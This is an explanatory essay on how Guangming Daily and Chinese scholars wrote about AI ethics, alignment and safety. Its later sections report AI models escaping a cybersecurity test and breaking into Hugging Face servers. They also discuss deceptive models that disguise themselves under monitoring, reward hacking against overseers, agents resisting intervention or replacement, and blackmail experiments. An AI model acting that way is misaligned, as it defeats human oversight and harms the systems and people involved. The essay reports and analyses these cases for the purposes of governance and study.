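# Guangming Daily and Chinese scholarly writing on AI ethics and safety

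## The newspaper and its articles on AI ethics up to 2022

Guangming Daily (光明日报) is a national newspaper of the Chinese Communist Party, based in Beijing and aimed at intellectuals such as academics, teachers, scientists and people who work in culture. Besides news, it prints long articles by university scholars, some of them on the ethics, governance and safety of artificial intelligence (AI). These articles carry the scholars' names, but the editors who accept them answer to the Party's propaganda department. They are scholarly opinion that has passed political screening, and how much an article reveals about official thinking depends a good deal on who signs it and where in the paper it appears.

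The China Democratic League, one of the small parties that accept Communist leadership, founded Guangming Daily on 16 June 1949. The Communist Party has run it since 1982, and in 1994 put it directly under the Party's Central Publicity Department. Its publishing house has deputy-ministerial rank, a step below People's Daily, the official newspaper of the Party's Central Committee. Circulation reached 1.5 million in 1987 but had dropped to 800,000 by 1993, when independent publications were drawing readers away. The editors responded by printing less about politics and more about culture and science, which are still the paper's usual subjects.

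Guangming Daily published its most famous article, "Practice is the Sole Criterion for Testing Truth", on 11 May 1978. The article attacked the "Two Whatevers", the doctrine that all of Mao Zedong's decisions and instructions must stand. Hu Fuming, a philosophy teacher at Nanjing University, wrote the first draft, but the editors credited the article to the paper's "special commentator", which gave it institutional authority. Almost every major newspaper reprinted it, and it helped Deng Xiaoping defeat Hua Guofeng, Mao's successor.

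### How scholars appear in the paper

Guangming Daily publishes scholars' work in several formats. Its theory pages carry longer articles, mostly by academics, that explain or develop Party ideas, and its think-tank pages carry policy advice from research institutes. The newspaper also runs interviews with scholars, written up by reporters, and shorter essays in named columns. One column, 学思践悟 (roughly "study, reflect, practise, grasp"), ran *人工智能治理的伦理意蕴* ("The ethical meaning of AI governance", 2026) by Jiang Yong, a lecturer at the School of Marxism of Nanjing Normal University. The essay begins with a quotation from a speech by Xi Jinping, the Party's leader, then moves from passages of Marx to policy proposals.

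A signed article, published under a scholar's name and affiliation, ranks below a commentary in the newspaper's own name. Party newspapers mark the difference openly. The People's Daily website, which in July 2026 reprinted Guangming Daily's *为AI创新系好“第一粒扣子”* (2026), a piece that opens with face-swapping fraud, has separate menu entries for editorials (社论), for articles by "this paper's commentator" (本报评论员) and for house pen names such as Ren Zhongping and Zhong Sheng. An editorial gives the newspaper's institutional position, while a signed article shows only that the editors found this argument acceptable, at this moment, from an author of this standing. A professor's warning in Guangming Daily that people may lose control of AI shows that a Party newspaper is willing to print the warning, but it does not commit the Central Committee to anything.

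Academics have practical reasons to publish in Guangming Daily. Officials read it, and many Chinese universities credit a full-length theory article in research assessment much as they would a journal paper. In *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics?*, a review of Chinese journal articles on the subject, Zhu (2022) writes that the government wants more "discourse power" (话语权), a larger say in how the world discusses and regulates AI, and that scholars have followed its lead by taking part in international exchanges. Zhu also notes that scholars hold the most important posts on China's AI governance committees. Xue Lan, who directs a science policy institute, chairs the committee that drafted the official AI principles of 2019. A newspaper article explaining an official text is therefore not always simply a response to it, since the scholar may have helped to write the text.

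The Berlin think tank MERICS similarly found in *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives* (2021) that local governments, companies, academia and the public shape China's AI ethics debate alongside the Party centre.

### Telling the paper's own articles from reprints

The paper's website, Guangming Online (光明网), publishes the paper's articles alongside work from other newspapers and reports by the website's own staff. All three have the same layout, but the line under the headline that begins with 来源 ("source") gives each article's origin.

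The line above Jiang's essay reads "光明网-《光明日报》" (Guangming Online, followed by Guangming Daily) and links to the digital copy of the print edition of 11 September 2026, so the essay is the newspaper's own article. Lin Shengliang's *智能机器人的传播风险及其治理路径* (2026), an essay on the communication risks of intelligent robots, is a reprint from a different newspaper, Chinese Social Sciences Today (中国社会科学报), which is named in its source line. A reader could easily take it for a Guangming Daily theory article because it appears in the website's theory channel with Lin's byline and affiliation as a professor of journalism at Jinan University. The website also reprints interviews. Its technology channel carries People's Daily Overseas Edition's *当机器开始思考，人类如何与之相处？* (2026), in which two AI experts discuss how people should live with thinking machines.

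If only 光明网 is listed as the source, the item is normally the website's own. An example is Guangming Online's *如何给智能体划边界？* (2026), a reporter's account of cybersecurity specialist Fang Binxing's conference talk on AI agents.

Other websites sometimes blur the distinction between print and web articles when they copy them. China Youth Daily's site gives 光明网 as the source of Ding Yihao's *协同推进全球人工智能伦理治理* (2026), an essay on the global governance of AI ethics, which would make it a web item. But the text ends with "Guangming Daily, 20 October 2026, page 6", and only the printed paper has page numbers, so the essay appeared in print.

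### Four official texts, 2018 to 2022

In October 2018 the Politburo, the Party's inner leadership of about two dozen people, held a study session on AI. Xi told its members to assess and guard against the technology's potential risks and to keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable" (安全、可靠、可控). Zhang Zhaoxiang, Zhang Jiyu and Tan Tieniu recall in *人工智能伦理问题的现状分析与对策* (2021) that Xi also asked for multidisciplinary research on the legal, ethical and social questions, as the State Council, China's cabinet, had already done in its 2017 AI plan.

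The first of Xi's three adjectives, *anquan* (安全), means both "safe" and "secure". It can refer to accidents and misuse or to cyberattacks and political stability, and official texts seldom specify which. Jiang quotes Xi using the same three words in 2026.

The National New Generation AI Governance Expert Committee, which works under the Ministry of Science and Technology, issued its eight governance principles in June 2019 under the motto "develop responsible AI". They are harmony and friendliness, fairness and justice, inclusion and sharing, respect for privacy, safety and controllability, shared responsibility, open cooperation, and agile governance, which means that regulators adjust the rules as the technology changes.

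On 25 September 2021 the same committee published ethical norms that add detail to the principles. The committee's *《新一代人工智能伦理规范》发布* contains six basic requirements: to advance human well-being, promote fairness, protect privacy and security, keep AI controllable and trustworthy, strengthen responsibility, and improve people's understanding of ethics. Eighteen specific requirements follow, five for those who manage AI, four for developers, four for suppliers and five for users.

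In March 2022 the general offices of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued their Opinions on strengthening the governance of science and technology ethics (科技伦理), the official term for ethical rules and reviews in research. The Opinions come from a much higher level than the two committee documents and cover all of science. In AI, as in medicine and the life sciences, they require an ethics review committee for sensitive research. Their five principles are human well-being, respect for the right to life, fairness, reasonable control of risk, and openness.

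These five have since become stock phrases. Leng Ming (2026), a vice-president of Jinggangshan University, lists them in the same order in *以科技伦理守住AI时代育人底线*, an article in another newspaper, China Education Daily. Leng calls them the basic principles of scientific activity, without mentioning the Opinions, and applies them to essays and theses that students write with AI.

The controllability requirement in the 2021 norms gives people the right to refuse an AI service, and to leave an interaction with an AI system or halt its operation at any time, so that AI "always" remains under human control. Suppliers must be ready to help the responsible parties intervene in a system. Under the sixth basic requirement, people should neither underestimate nor exaggerate ethical risks, which is relevant to anyone who writes about AI in the Chinese press. The norms attach no penalties. Their stated purpose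 is guidance, and they leave companies, universities and other bodies to write more detailed rules of their own.

### What scholars wrote in the same years

A short search found no signed Guangming Daily articles on AI from 2018 to 2022, and therefore none responding to these four texts. The search was too short to rule out such articles. Scholars' writing and speeches elsewhere are a partial substitute.

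In 2018 Tan Tieniu, a professor of computer vision, lectured the standing committee of China's legislature on AI's development and its effects on society. The DigiChina project translated the lecture that November as *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*. Three years later Tan wrote the journal article on AI ethics mentioned above with a colleague from the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation and a legal scholar from Renmin University. They finished revising it on 1 November 2021, five weeks after the committee's norms came out. Zhang and colleagues propose a system with five supports: education reform, ethical norms, technical tools, legal regulation and international cooperation.

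A newspaper report from 2019 comes closer to the genre. *科学研究怎样守好伦理之门*, on Huanqiu, the website of Global Times, collects remarks by members of the Chinese Academy of Sciences at a symposium on science ethics. Its origin is unclear, and it could be a reprint from almost any paper. Ouyang Zhongcan names gene editing and AI together as technologies that make ethical regulation indispensable. People had in mind He Jiankui's announcement, in November 2018, of twin girls born from embryos with edited genes, and Xu Zhihong's remarks are about gene editing. AI came under the same official heading as the gene-editing scandal, which may help to explain why the Opinions of 2022 rely so heavily on review committees, a tool of medical research.

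The fullest picture comes from Zhu's study in *AI & Society*. Zhu searched China's main academic database for articles on "AI ethics" in leading social science journals between 2011 and 2020, and coded 262 of them by the issues they raise, the remedies they propose and the guidelines they cite. Of the 328 articles that the search first returned, 289 were from 2020 and only three from before 2019, so the study mainly covers 2019 and 2020, after Xi's study session and nearly all after the 2019 principles. The norms and the Opinions came too late to influence these articles, but one can still ask how far the norms cover the concerns scholars had raised.

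| Issue in the journal articles | Times it came up | Nearest provision in the 2021 norms |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 99 | Consent to the use of personal data; a ban on stealing or leaking it |
| Equality | 95 | Fair access; checks for bias in data and algorithms |
| Human agency | 88 | The right to refuse, leave or halt an AI system |
| Responsibility | 58 | Humans bear final responsibility |
| Security | 50 | A ban on uses that endanger national or public security |
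| Unemployment | 41 | None |
| Transparency | 37 | Explainable and auditable systems |

The match is close, except on jobs. This is not enough to show that the journals influenced the committee, because scholars in other countries were raising most of the same issues and the committee's members were scholars themselves. Zhu examines the binding rules on personal data and recommendation algorithms that China adopted soon afterwards, but cannot tell whether they were a response to the academics or just part of the government's campaign against large technology companies.

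The scholars wanted remedies that went beyond the norms. They proposed new legislation 69 times and new ethical principles 52 times, and Zhu concludes that they preferred binding law to voluntary rules. International cooperation was the least common of the nine kinds of proposal, appearing 23 times.

They also disagreed about human agency. Some held that people must remain at the centre of any ethics of AI. Others thought this short-sighted. Zeng Yi, lead author of the Beijing AI Principles, which a research institute published in 2019, argued in an interview that future AI systems might become self-conscious or become moral agents, and that people would then also have to change to live with them. Zeng called this goal "symbiosis". The committee in effect took the human-centred view in the norms of 2021. The norms contain a phrase about harmony between humans and machines, but everything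 of substance in them is human-centred: people decide, are responsible, and can switch the system off.

The journal articles cited a wide range of authorities, most often European texts. The EU's data protection law was cited 43 times and its guidelines for trustworthy AI 40 times. Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics were cited 37 times, and the Chinese government's own 2019 principles 21 times. By contrast, the Guangming Daily essays by Jiang and Ding both argue from Xi's words rather than from European regulations, though these are the only essays from the newspaper available for comparison and date from 2026. The journals and the newspaper have similar authors. Only seven of the 262 journal articles had an author from the natural sciences or engineering, and Jiang and Ding both teach in schools of Marxism.

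The journal articles mostly used foreign examples of AI gone wrong. Google came up 41 times, Facebook 32 and Microsoft 21, while ByteDance, the Chinese company named most often, came up eight times. Zhu found very little about systems that the Chinese government runs, such as facial recognition for surveillance. The official text is blunter on this point than the scholarship, because one of its norms for managers forbids the improper use of power against people's privacy, freedom and dignity. MERICS, writing from outside China, describes the same tension between a real concern for AI ethics and the use of mass surveillance and ethnic profiling. Zhu considers two explanations for the missing domestic cases, that authors avoided them or that journals filtered them out, and does not choose between them. Either pressure should be at least as strong at Guangming Daily, which the Publicity Department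 supervises directly.

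## Articles on ChatGPT, value alignment and public opinion from 2023

Chinese scholars turned to generative AI (systems that produce text and images) soon after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Wuhan University Library counted 335 papers on AI-generated content in China's main academic database for 2022 and 3,188 for 2023 (*人工智能生成内容（AIGC）主题论文分析*, 2024). The count excludes newspapers, but Guangming Daily draws its articles from the same academics.

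Chatbots also changed the debate, because they write answers themselves instead of choosing among things people have written, as recommendation algorithms do. Some of those answers concern history, politics, and right and wrong, so it matters which values they contain and who put them there. Scholars discuss this partly as value alignment (价值对齐), making an AI system's goals and behaviour agree with human values, and partly as ideological security (意识形态安全), the Party's term for protecting its official ideas and its influence over public opinion.

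The official press was using the vocabulary of alignment by mid-2023. Science and Technology Daily's *AI Regulation Needs Global Commitment* (2023) begins with the requirement that AI be safe, controllable and aligned with human intentions and values. A month earlier, Shen Qiusha (2023) of the Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Bao interviewed Zeng Yi, who defended an open letter calling for a six-month pause on models more powerful than GPT-4.

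### Liu Chao's case for "shared" alignment

Liu Chao, a neuroscientist at Beijing Normal University, wrote *From “Values Calibration” to “Shared Values Calibration”* for Guangming Daily in June 2023. Liu (2023) argues that people will not be able to impose their values on a powerful AI and should negotiate common values with it instead. Liu's laboratory has posted the original manuscript in a rough English translation that uses “calibration” for “alignment”.

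Liu first complains that nobody has defined what AI should be aligned with. Declarations on alignment ask AI to respect human "interests", "dignity" or "autonomy", but a clever machine could evade these terms by redefining them, most easily by redefining "human". The more careful proposals do not satisfy Liu either. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wants machines to serve human preferences, but people have often preferred war. Iason Gabriel of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, suggests aligning AI with shared moral ideas such as human rights, with principles that people would choose without knowing their own place in society, or with the results of democratic voting. Liu thinks these proposals all assume that people are rational. Zeng's idea of giving AI empathy and altruism allows for emotion, but only pleasant emotions.

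AI companies try to remove the unpleasant half through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. Liu fears that this leaves a model naive. If someone tells it to fill the sugar bottle with arsenic and put it in the cupboard, it has to recognise the malicious intention in order to refuse. It also has to recognise that storing cockroach pills in a box labelled "poison" is sensible. But a model that learns about malice may become somewhat malicious itself, and Liu admits that the result is hard to predict.

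Liu's central argument is that people have published everything they know about controlling AI, along with every way they can think of for an AI to escape, and a strong AI with a search engine could read all of it in seconds. Liu contrasts this with creation myths, in which the gods keep control because humans do not know how the gods made them. Humans are the gods of AI, but they have not kept their knowledge secret. The only solution Liu can imagine, drawn from the *Three-Body Problem* novels, is for a lone hero to devise a method of control and never tell anyone or write it down, but Liu does not expect such a hero to appear.

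If control fails, Liu prefers bargaining to a ban. People and AI would openly agree on values acceptable to both, and people would have to change as well. AI would help unify humanity's conflicting values "gently", through education and behaviour modification. Liu proposes curiosity as a shared goal, in the form of exploring, changing and creating ("EC2"), because the task never ends and progress can be measured. It could even be used to measure a person's value. Liu expects little from human-centred goals such as protecting human dignity or preserving human civilisation, and thinks they may backfire. Liu leaves open what people would bring to the partnership, but tentatively suggests consciousness, creativity, and emotion as a possible source of true randomness.

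The argument from openness is a good objection to safeguards that depend on secrecy, but a much weaker one to methods designed to work in the open. Russell's machine is supposed to know that it is unsure what people want, and to defer to them for that reason, so reading Russell's book would not help it escape. More generally, a system that already wants what people want gains no motive to escape by reading how it came to want this. Publicity could still do harm if a model imitates the bad behaviour it reads about, as Liu mentions, but that is a problem with training data, which developers can change.

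A worse problem with bargaining is that people can't hold a strong AI to an agreement if it can defeat every form of control. The AI would already have to care about keeping promises or about the shared goal, and making it care is the alignment problem again. Liu writes only that people must give the AI enough reasons. EC2 also offers people little protection, since a powerful system that values changing the universe might want to change them too. That may be why Liu has to look for some irreplaceable human contribution at the end.

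Liu expected that people would soon need AI detectors to judge whether a student's essay was original. Chinese universities now use such detectors, but a Guangming Online commentary of November 2026 describes how unreliable they are. After the academic database CNKI updated its detector on 24 October, users complained that their scores had jumped and that the tool flagged classic works of literature and even authors' names. CNKI's own customer service says the score is only for reference, and Nanjing University does not treat it as proof of originality. The commentator wants examiners to look at the research process and the quality of the argument. Liu was therefore right about the demand for detectors but probably wrong that people would have no other way to judge.

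Philosophers have worked on similar ideas in academic journals. In *人工智能伦理治理范式：从价值对齐到价值共生*, Xia Yonghong proposes "value symbiosis", which rests on mutual benefit and mutual recognition between people and AI. *人工智能价值对齐中的元价值规范探析*, a reply to this criticism, treats symbiosis as a bottom-up approach within ordinary value alignment that cannot replace top-down design. The same objection applies to Liu, because whoever builds the first version of the AI must choose its values before any negotiation can start.

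In *逆向价值对齐困境下人工智能治理范式重构*, Sun Kaiqi and Wang Jue worry about values flowing from AI to people, which Liu welcomes. They call this "reverse value alignment" and describe three stages: the AI deceives people about its values, people hand over authority, and finally the AI "colonises" them. Liu's plan to let AI unify human values through education would be hard to distinguish from this, at least for the people being educated. Sun and Wang's position is still close to Liu's, since they too want to treat people and AI as two subjects in balance.

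Liu's later work is more conventional. *由“心”及“智”* (Jin Shaoxiong and Liu, 2025) reviews what psychology can contribute to alignment, with the aim of making AI systems fit human values better. Liu's affiliations on that paper include a Beijing key laboratory for AI safety and "superalignment", the alignment of AI more capable than people. The paper's goal is the one that the 2023 manuscript described as extremely difficult and proposed replacing, though this does not prove that Liu had a change of mind.

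### What Liu's note reveals about the editing

Liu's laboratory states in a note above the manuscript that the text differs significantly from the article in Guangming Daily. Five searches did not find the printed version, so what was cut, added or softened is unknown. The note does not identify who made the changes. Liu may have made them, with or without a request from the editors.

The reasons are just as uncertain. In English the manuscript runs to more than 3,000 words, which is long for a newspaper article, so lack of space could explain a great deal. A political editor might also have objected to Liu's call to abandon human-centred thinking, since the government committee's 2021 norms keep AI under human control, but this is a guess. The laboratory belongs to a state university and put the original online, which suggests that nobody there regarded its ideas as forbidden.

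### Whose values the models carry

In the video talk *向善而行：守牢科技发展安全线* on the newspaper's website, Lu Di (2026) defines value alignment as keeping AI's output and actions consistent with the ethical values of human society, and calls it a problem of global governance as well as a technical one. Liu had asked whether human values could serve as a standard. Writers in the 2026 articles mostly assume that they can, and ask whose values the models have now.

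No Guangming Daily article on ideological security from 2023 to 2025 turned up, and the fullest versions of the argument come from other papers that the website reprinted in 2026. Zhang Yichun's *人工智能时代的中华文化主体性* (2026) was written for Study Times, the newspaper of the Central Party School, which trains senior officials. People who would once have looked something up in a book now ask a chatbot, and Zhang believes that chatbots are becoming the "knowledge authority" of a new generation and quietly reshaping its worldview. Because the training data is mostly English, the answers carry Western assumptions. One of Zhang's examples is the Chinese *long* (龙), which loses its meaning when translated as "dragon". Zhang wants institutions to put Chinese culture into a form that models can learn from, and developers to build Chinese ideas into the data and design.

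In *人工智能与语料库协同构建中国自主知识体系* (Chinese Social Sciences Today, 2026), Xiong Anjing and Liu Dahai also attribute models' cultural imbalance to English training text. They add that RLHF can turn the opinions of a uniform group of raters into a training signal, so that a model treats another culture's normal ways of speaking as "unsafe" and suppresses them. They want larger Chinese text collections and common standards for labelling and exchanging the data. Their aims go well beyond correcting a cultural imbalance, because they also want AI governance to ensure the "correct political direction" of research.

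In Guangming Daily, scholars apply the argument mainly to relations between countries. Xue Lan (2026), in *推动全球人工智能治理制度构建*, writes that developing countries risk having their languages, cultures and values "defined" by others, and recommends open-source models that each country can adapt. Jiang Yong's essay in the newspaper's named column, published a month earlier, warns against "value hegemony" in the guise of technical standards. Liao Fan (2026), in *向上向善，携手推进全球人工智能治理*, adds that biased models worsen discrimination in the countries that import them. These few articles are not enough to tell whether the newspaper avoids the domestic version of the argument or the search missed it.

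The writers disagree about whether AI has values. Liao calls the technology neutral and blames the people who apply it. Zhang Yichun insists that AI was never neutral, because choices about data and feedback go into every model. A regulator who agrees with Liao will concentrate on uses, while one who agrees with Zhang will want some control over the training data. Liao's example of exporting biased models fits Zhang's view better.

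*生成式人工智能的价值对齐比较研究* (Hu Zhengrong and Yan Jiaqi, 2024) compares OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo with Ernie 4.0, from the Chinese company Baidu. The models wrote 720 commentaries on the ten leading international news stories of each year from 2012 to 2023, in response to prompts that specified different values. Their default values differed clearly along national lines, and Ernie better reflected the values that China officially promotes. GPT-4 Turbo was better at adopting a set of values on request.

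This supports the idea that models have a national slant. It does not show that English text causes the slant, because Baidu also tuned Ernie for Chinese users and under Chinese rules. Since August 2023 those rules have required generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". If a prompt can change a model's apparent values, tuning probably matters as much as the language of the training text, and collecting more Chinese text might achieve less than Zhang Yichun and Xiong expect.

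### Public opinion and the meaning of *anquan*

Chang Jiang (2026) explains in a People's Daily article, *善用人工智能技术促进文明交流互鉴*, that recommendation algorithms built to maximise traffic harden prejudice by favouring sensational and stereotyped material, while deepfakes and manipulated algorithms erode trust. Chang proposes labels on generated content, ways to trace its source, fact-checking, a right to appeal, and expert review of what AI produces about history, religion and major public issues. Chang also lists "historical nihilism" as a danger, using the Party's term for accounts of the past that undermine its own.

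In *读懂AI决策逻辑，莫让算法推荐“牵着走”* (2026), a video for the national cybersecurity week, Guangming Online instead blames platforms that optimise for viewing time and sales, so that users follow a path laid out for them while thinking they are choosing. It calls for developers to treat users as ends and for users to be more sceptical. The video does not discuss politics.

Official media also have a competitive interest in the subject. Li Lingtao, Zhang Zhijun and Li Yang (2026), in *主流媒体系统性变革的底层逻辑困境与制度性应对*, cite official figures of 602 million generative AI users in December 2025, up 141.7 per cent in a year. They treat AI as a new kind of medium that answers people individually, while "mainstream" (in China, official) outlets still broadcast to them. They advise those outlets to involve the public and compete rather than restrict chatbots.

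*“指尖监督”让AI应用乱象无所遁形* (Zhang Xiaoyu, 2026) describes a four-month state campaign to restrict AI content. The Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, invited the public to report 14 kinds of AI abuse, including false information, missing labels, distorted versions of classic novels and mass-produced junk that Zhang calls "digital swill".

The articles use *anquan* for quite different things, often without defining it. Liao gives the clearest technical account, dividing the risks into internal faults, such as invented answers, bias and software flaws, and misuse by criminals or terrorists for deepfakes, cyberattacks or dangerous materials. Chang calls for a "safe and trustworthy" line of defence against threats that include unwelcome history and malicious manipulation of opinion, which extends the word to political stability. Xue writes that AI *anquan* is technically demanding and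 politically sensitive, but the politics here are international, because national safety institutes have lined up with rival blocs and hardly cooperate.

### The Third Plenum's call for AI safety supervision

At its Third Plenum in July 2024, a meeting that usually deals with long-term reform, the Party's Central Committee called for China to "establish an AI safety supervision system" (建立人工智能安全监管制度). The clause is in the national security chapter of the resulting Decision, in a paragraph on public safety that also covers industrial accidents, food, medicines and biosecurity. It comes right after a call for stronger cybersecurity. Generative AI appears separately, in the chapter on culture. There, just after a line on managing news propaganda and online opinion together, the Central Committee asked for better mechanisms to develop and manage the technology. The Decision thus separates accidents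 and attacks from public opinion more clearly than most of the articles do.

The clause leaves everything else open, including which systems are dangerous enough to need supervision, who tests them, who pays for harm and which agency is in charge. No Guangming Daily commentary on the clause turned up. The closest substitute is a People's Daily article from December 2026 by Zhang Hongshi (2026), head of the Guangxi Academy of Social Sciences. It sets out how to build a "safe and controllable" system for developing AI, and Guangming Online published a summary.

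Zhang Hongshi wants risk management throughout a system's life, with monitoring, early warning, emergency response, and records that allow investigators to trace responsibility. The summary includes no risk tiers like those in the EU's AI law, which places heavier duties on riskier systems. Under this proposal, the government supervises, companies are responsible, the industry disciplines itself and the public keeps watch. This formula is familiar in Chinese regulation, but it does not settle which ministry has final authority or how a court should divide blame between a developer and a user. Zhang also wants the rules to be flexible without weakening the authority of the law.

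In Guangming Daily, Xue is more specific about testing and proposes that countries recognise each other's safety evaluations. Xue would leave the technical work to standards bodies and research institutes, while the large powers negotiate the sensitive questions directly. Mutual recognition would help a company that sells the same model in several countries, but it depends on each country already having tests worth recognising.

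Meanwhile, regulators have been adding rules one at a time. In the People's Daily commentary *驾驭好人工智能这匹千里马*, Meng Fanzhe (2026) points to the measures on labelling AI-generated content and to a mandatory national standard on the safety of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. Labels help readers recognise generated text, whatever its politics, while the agent standard deals with what a machine might do without instructions.

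## Loss of control and superintelligence in articles of 2025 and 2026

Loss of control (失控) is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Chinese newspapers got an example in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a cybersecurity test. The test measured how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased model could exploit software flaws. OpenAI had relaxed their safety restrictions for the test but kept them off the internet. The models used a flaw to get online, inferred that the model-sharing platform Hugging Face might hold material about the test, and broke into its servers.

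Zhong Yan (2026) tells this story in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"), on the website of Qiushi, the Central Committee's theoretical journal. Zhong compares the models to an exam candidate who runs to the teacher's office to look for the answers, but *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), by the evaluation group METR, found that the agents mainly seemed to want to know how the test was scored. Zhong's main point holds either way: the models bore no malice and were only pursuing a narrow goal, and hundreds of small steps can add up to something no designer imagined. Zhong quotes Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance of complete loss of control, and Yann LeCun's reply that people are projecting their own behaviour onto machines. Zhong sides with those who think the risk is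 real, and blames lax American regulation for this case.

On 1 September Wang Lihong, a deputy bureau head at the Cyberspace Administration, used similar language when listing five kinds of AI risk for reporters. 央视新闻's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026), the state broadcaster's report, quotes Wang as saying that "extreme loss-of-control risk" is emerging and calls for a high degree of vigilance. Wang listed misuse as a separate risk. It was therefore politically safe for a scholar to raise loss of control in Guangming Daily that autumn.

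### Fan Yaolin's condition for general AI

A search of Guangming Daily for loss of control, superintelligence, artificial general intelligence and agents found articles only from September to November 2026. It did not cover 2025 separately, so there may be earlier ones. The one that deals with loss of control at length is *我们需要什么样的通用人工智能* ("What kind of artificial general intelligence do we need?"), on page 16 of the 5 November issue. It is by Fan Yaolin (2026), a researcher at a cybersecurity centre of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology.

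Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that is roughly as versatile as a person. Fan complains that both the people who celebrate new benchmark records and the people who call for a pause are arguing about how capable AI should become. Fan would first ask whether anyone can observe what a system does, trace the consequences to their cause, and constrain the system. According to Fan, steam engines and electricity changed society because people fitted them into institutions that could manage them and hold someone responsible.

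Fan describes harm that begins with agents. A chatbot's mistake stays in the conversation, but an agent that can operate other systems may send a wrong command or exceed its permissions. The error may then spread until nobody can tell who caused it or at which step. Fan calls such a system an "executor" rather than a tool that answers questions. Regulators should review all of its actions, much as a recent Chinese blue book on online advertising proposes to check a campaign from the first view to the final purchase.

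Fan then doubts that companies could build AGI first and control it afterwards with guardrails and red-teaming (deliberate attacks that look for weaknesses). A model that detects signs of training or monitoring may "disguise" itself, and a model that has learned to exploit flaws in its reward may go on to exploit the people and programs overseeing it. Defenders also have to block every route of attack, because an attacker needs only one. Fan concludes that safety should be like a building's load-bearing structure, and that society does not need an AGI that people cannot control after deployment, however capable it is.

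Fan names no method that would meet this demanding condition. The point about disguise also weakens Fan's own remedy, because if an agent behaves well whenever it detects monitoring, a clean log of its actions is poor evidence about what it will do later. Regulators would need some way to inspect the model's internal workings, or would have to limit the damage it could do. Still, Fan states the problem of deceptive AI clearly, and a Party newspaper printed the article under the name of a researcher at a ministry's institute.

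### AI as a tool

Eight days later, on page 11, the newspaper ran the opposite view in a column for academic debate. Zhang Min (2026), a professor at Jilin University's School of Marxism, argues in *人工智能“技术自主性”的三重审思* that AI only appears to be autonomous, because organisations set its goals and the standards for judging it. Zhang adds that its training data reflects particular historical conditions and power relations, so its seemingly independent judgements reproduce those of society, and that its development is limited by the hardware and computing power people produce.

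Zhang concedes that programmed instructions do not determine everything a system does. A recommendation algorithm, for example, optimises its own strategy and ends up shaping its users' preferences. But Zhang denies that this makes AI a new "knowing subject". Zhang argues that AI processes syntax but not meaning, and that its descriptions of what it is "thinking" are programmed responses with no self-reflection behind them. For a Marxist, only real people who act in the world and live in social relations can know anything. In Zhang's view, AI is at most an organism "in the sense of a coral reef".

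In *结果“一键输出”，科研过程还重要吗* (2026), an October interview in Guangming Daily, Luo Xiangang says that AI needs someone to give it an explicit objective, and that choosing the objective is the most important step in research. Luo directs an optics institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Jiang Yong's September essay also treats AI as a tool without purposes of its own. Liao Fan calls the technology neutral but adds that AI ethics "in a deeper sense" concerns whether humans keep control. Liao proposes international agreement on ethical norms to keep AI from becoming a force above humanity.

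Liao's worry is hard to reconcile with neutrality, and Zhang has a similar difficulty. Zhang first argues that AI is a tool, and later that it should always remain one, however autonomous it becomes. A hammer remains a tool without anyone's effort, so the second claim makes sense only if AI could become something else, or at least behave as if it had. Zhang proposes "traffic lights" for capital, supervision of platforms, rules against manipulative recommendations, and global cooperation. These proposals are about people and would be useful against a company that abuses an algorithm, but Zhang has no proposal for an agent that works around its operator.

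The tool view has influential support elsewhere in the Party press. In *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026), a set of essays in the Party journal Hongqi Wengao, Yang Jianlei calls the idea that AI is a "quasi-subject" a myth and warns that panic about machines replacing humans could lead to strategic misjudgement. Yet Yang also writes that machines are evolving from passive tools into "active collaborative agents". Yu Yongjie (2026) of Beijing Youth Daily knows about the escapes but still holds the tool view. In *最该被恐惧的，是手握“致命武器”的人* ("The ones to fear most are the people holding 'lethal weapons'"), Yu argues that people still choose the direction of research and decide whether to release models that break out. Yu thinks that Chinese people worry less about AI because they trust the state to restrain companies.

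### Whether a tool can deceive its users

Yu is right that OpenAI is responsible, whatever one's theory of machine agency, because it built the models, lowered their restrictions and ran the test. But assigning blame does not explain why the models left their enclosure or how engineers can prevent other models from doing the same.

According to Guangming Online's November report of his conference talk, the academician Fang Binxing sees no evidence that AI has self-awareness or feelings, and does not think the danger depends on them. He argues that if an agent can plan and revise its intermediate goals, and gives its objective more weight than its constraints, it will treat human intervention as an obstacle to the task and try to evade or resist it. Fang calls this risk "derived" because the agent does something that people neither expected nor authorised, although the technology has no defect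 in the ordinary sense. Besides the OpenAI case, he mentions experiments in which agents blackmailed people.

This answers most of Zhang's argument without contradicting it. Even if people set all of a system's final goals and it understands nothing, it could still resist replacement because replacement would leave its task unfinished. It could also behave differently during a safety inspection, which an ordinary tool such as a chainsaw does not do. The tool view can trace such deception to human goals, human data and careless training, but it cannot support the conclusion that a machine without purposes of its own will stay under its user's control.

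OpenAI had told its models to find exploits, which explains the hacking but not why they broke the one restriction still in force. A defender of the tool view could cite that instruction and call the experiments artificial, but the servers the models entered belonged to a real company. Commercial pressure may also make Fang's conditions more common. Li Dehao, who heads a digital industry institute in Guangdong, told People's Daily Overseas Edition that some businesses now give AI open-ended goals, such as running on its own and continuing to make money.

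Fang blames reinforcement learning, which rewards results, and contrasts it with older training that keeps a model to the correct process. Fang overstates the contrast, since a model can also learn deception by imitating human text, and developers can reward good process as well as good results. Fang proposes four prohibitions. AI may plan but not rewrite its ultimate goals, improve itself but not approve its own upgrades, use resources but not set up a self-sustaining cycle of expansion, and use tools but not widen its own permissions. The fourth prohibition bears directly on what happened at OpenAI. The first would not have helped, because by Fang's account an agent can become dangerous while pursuing the goal it was given.

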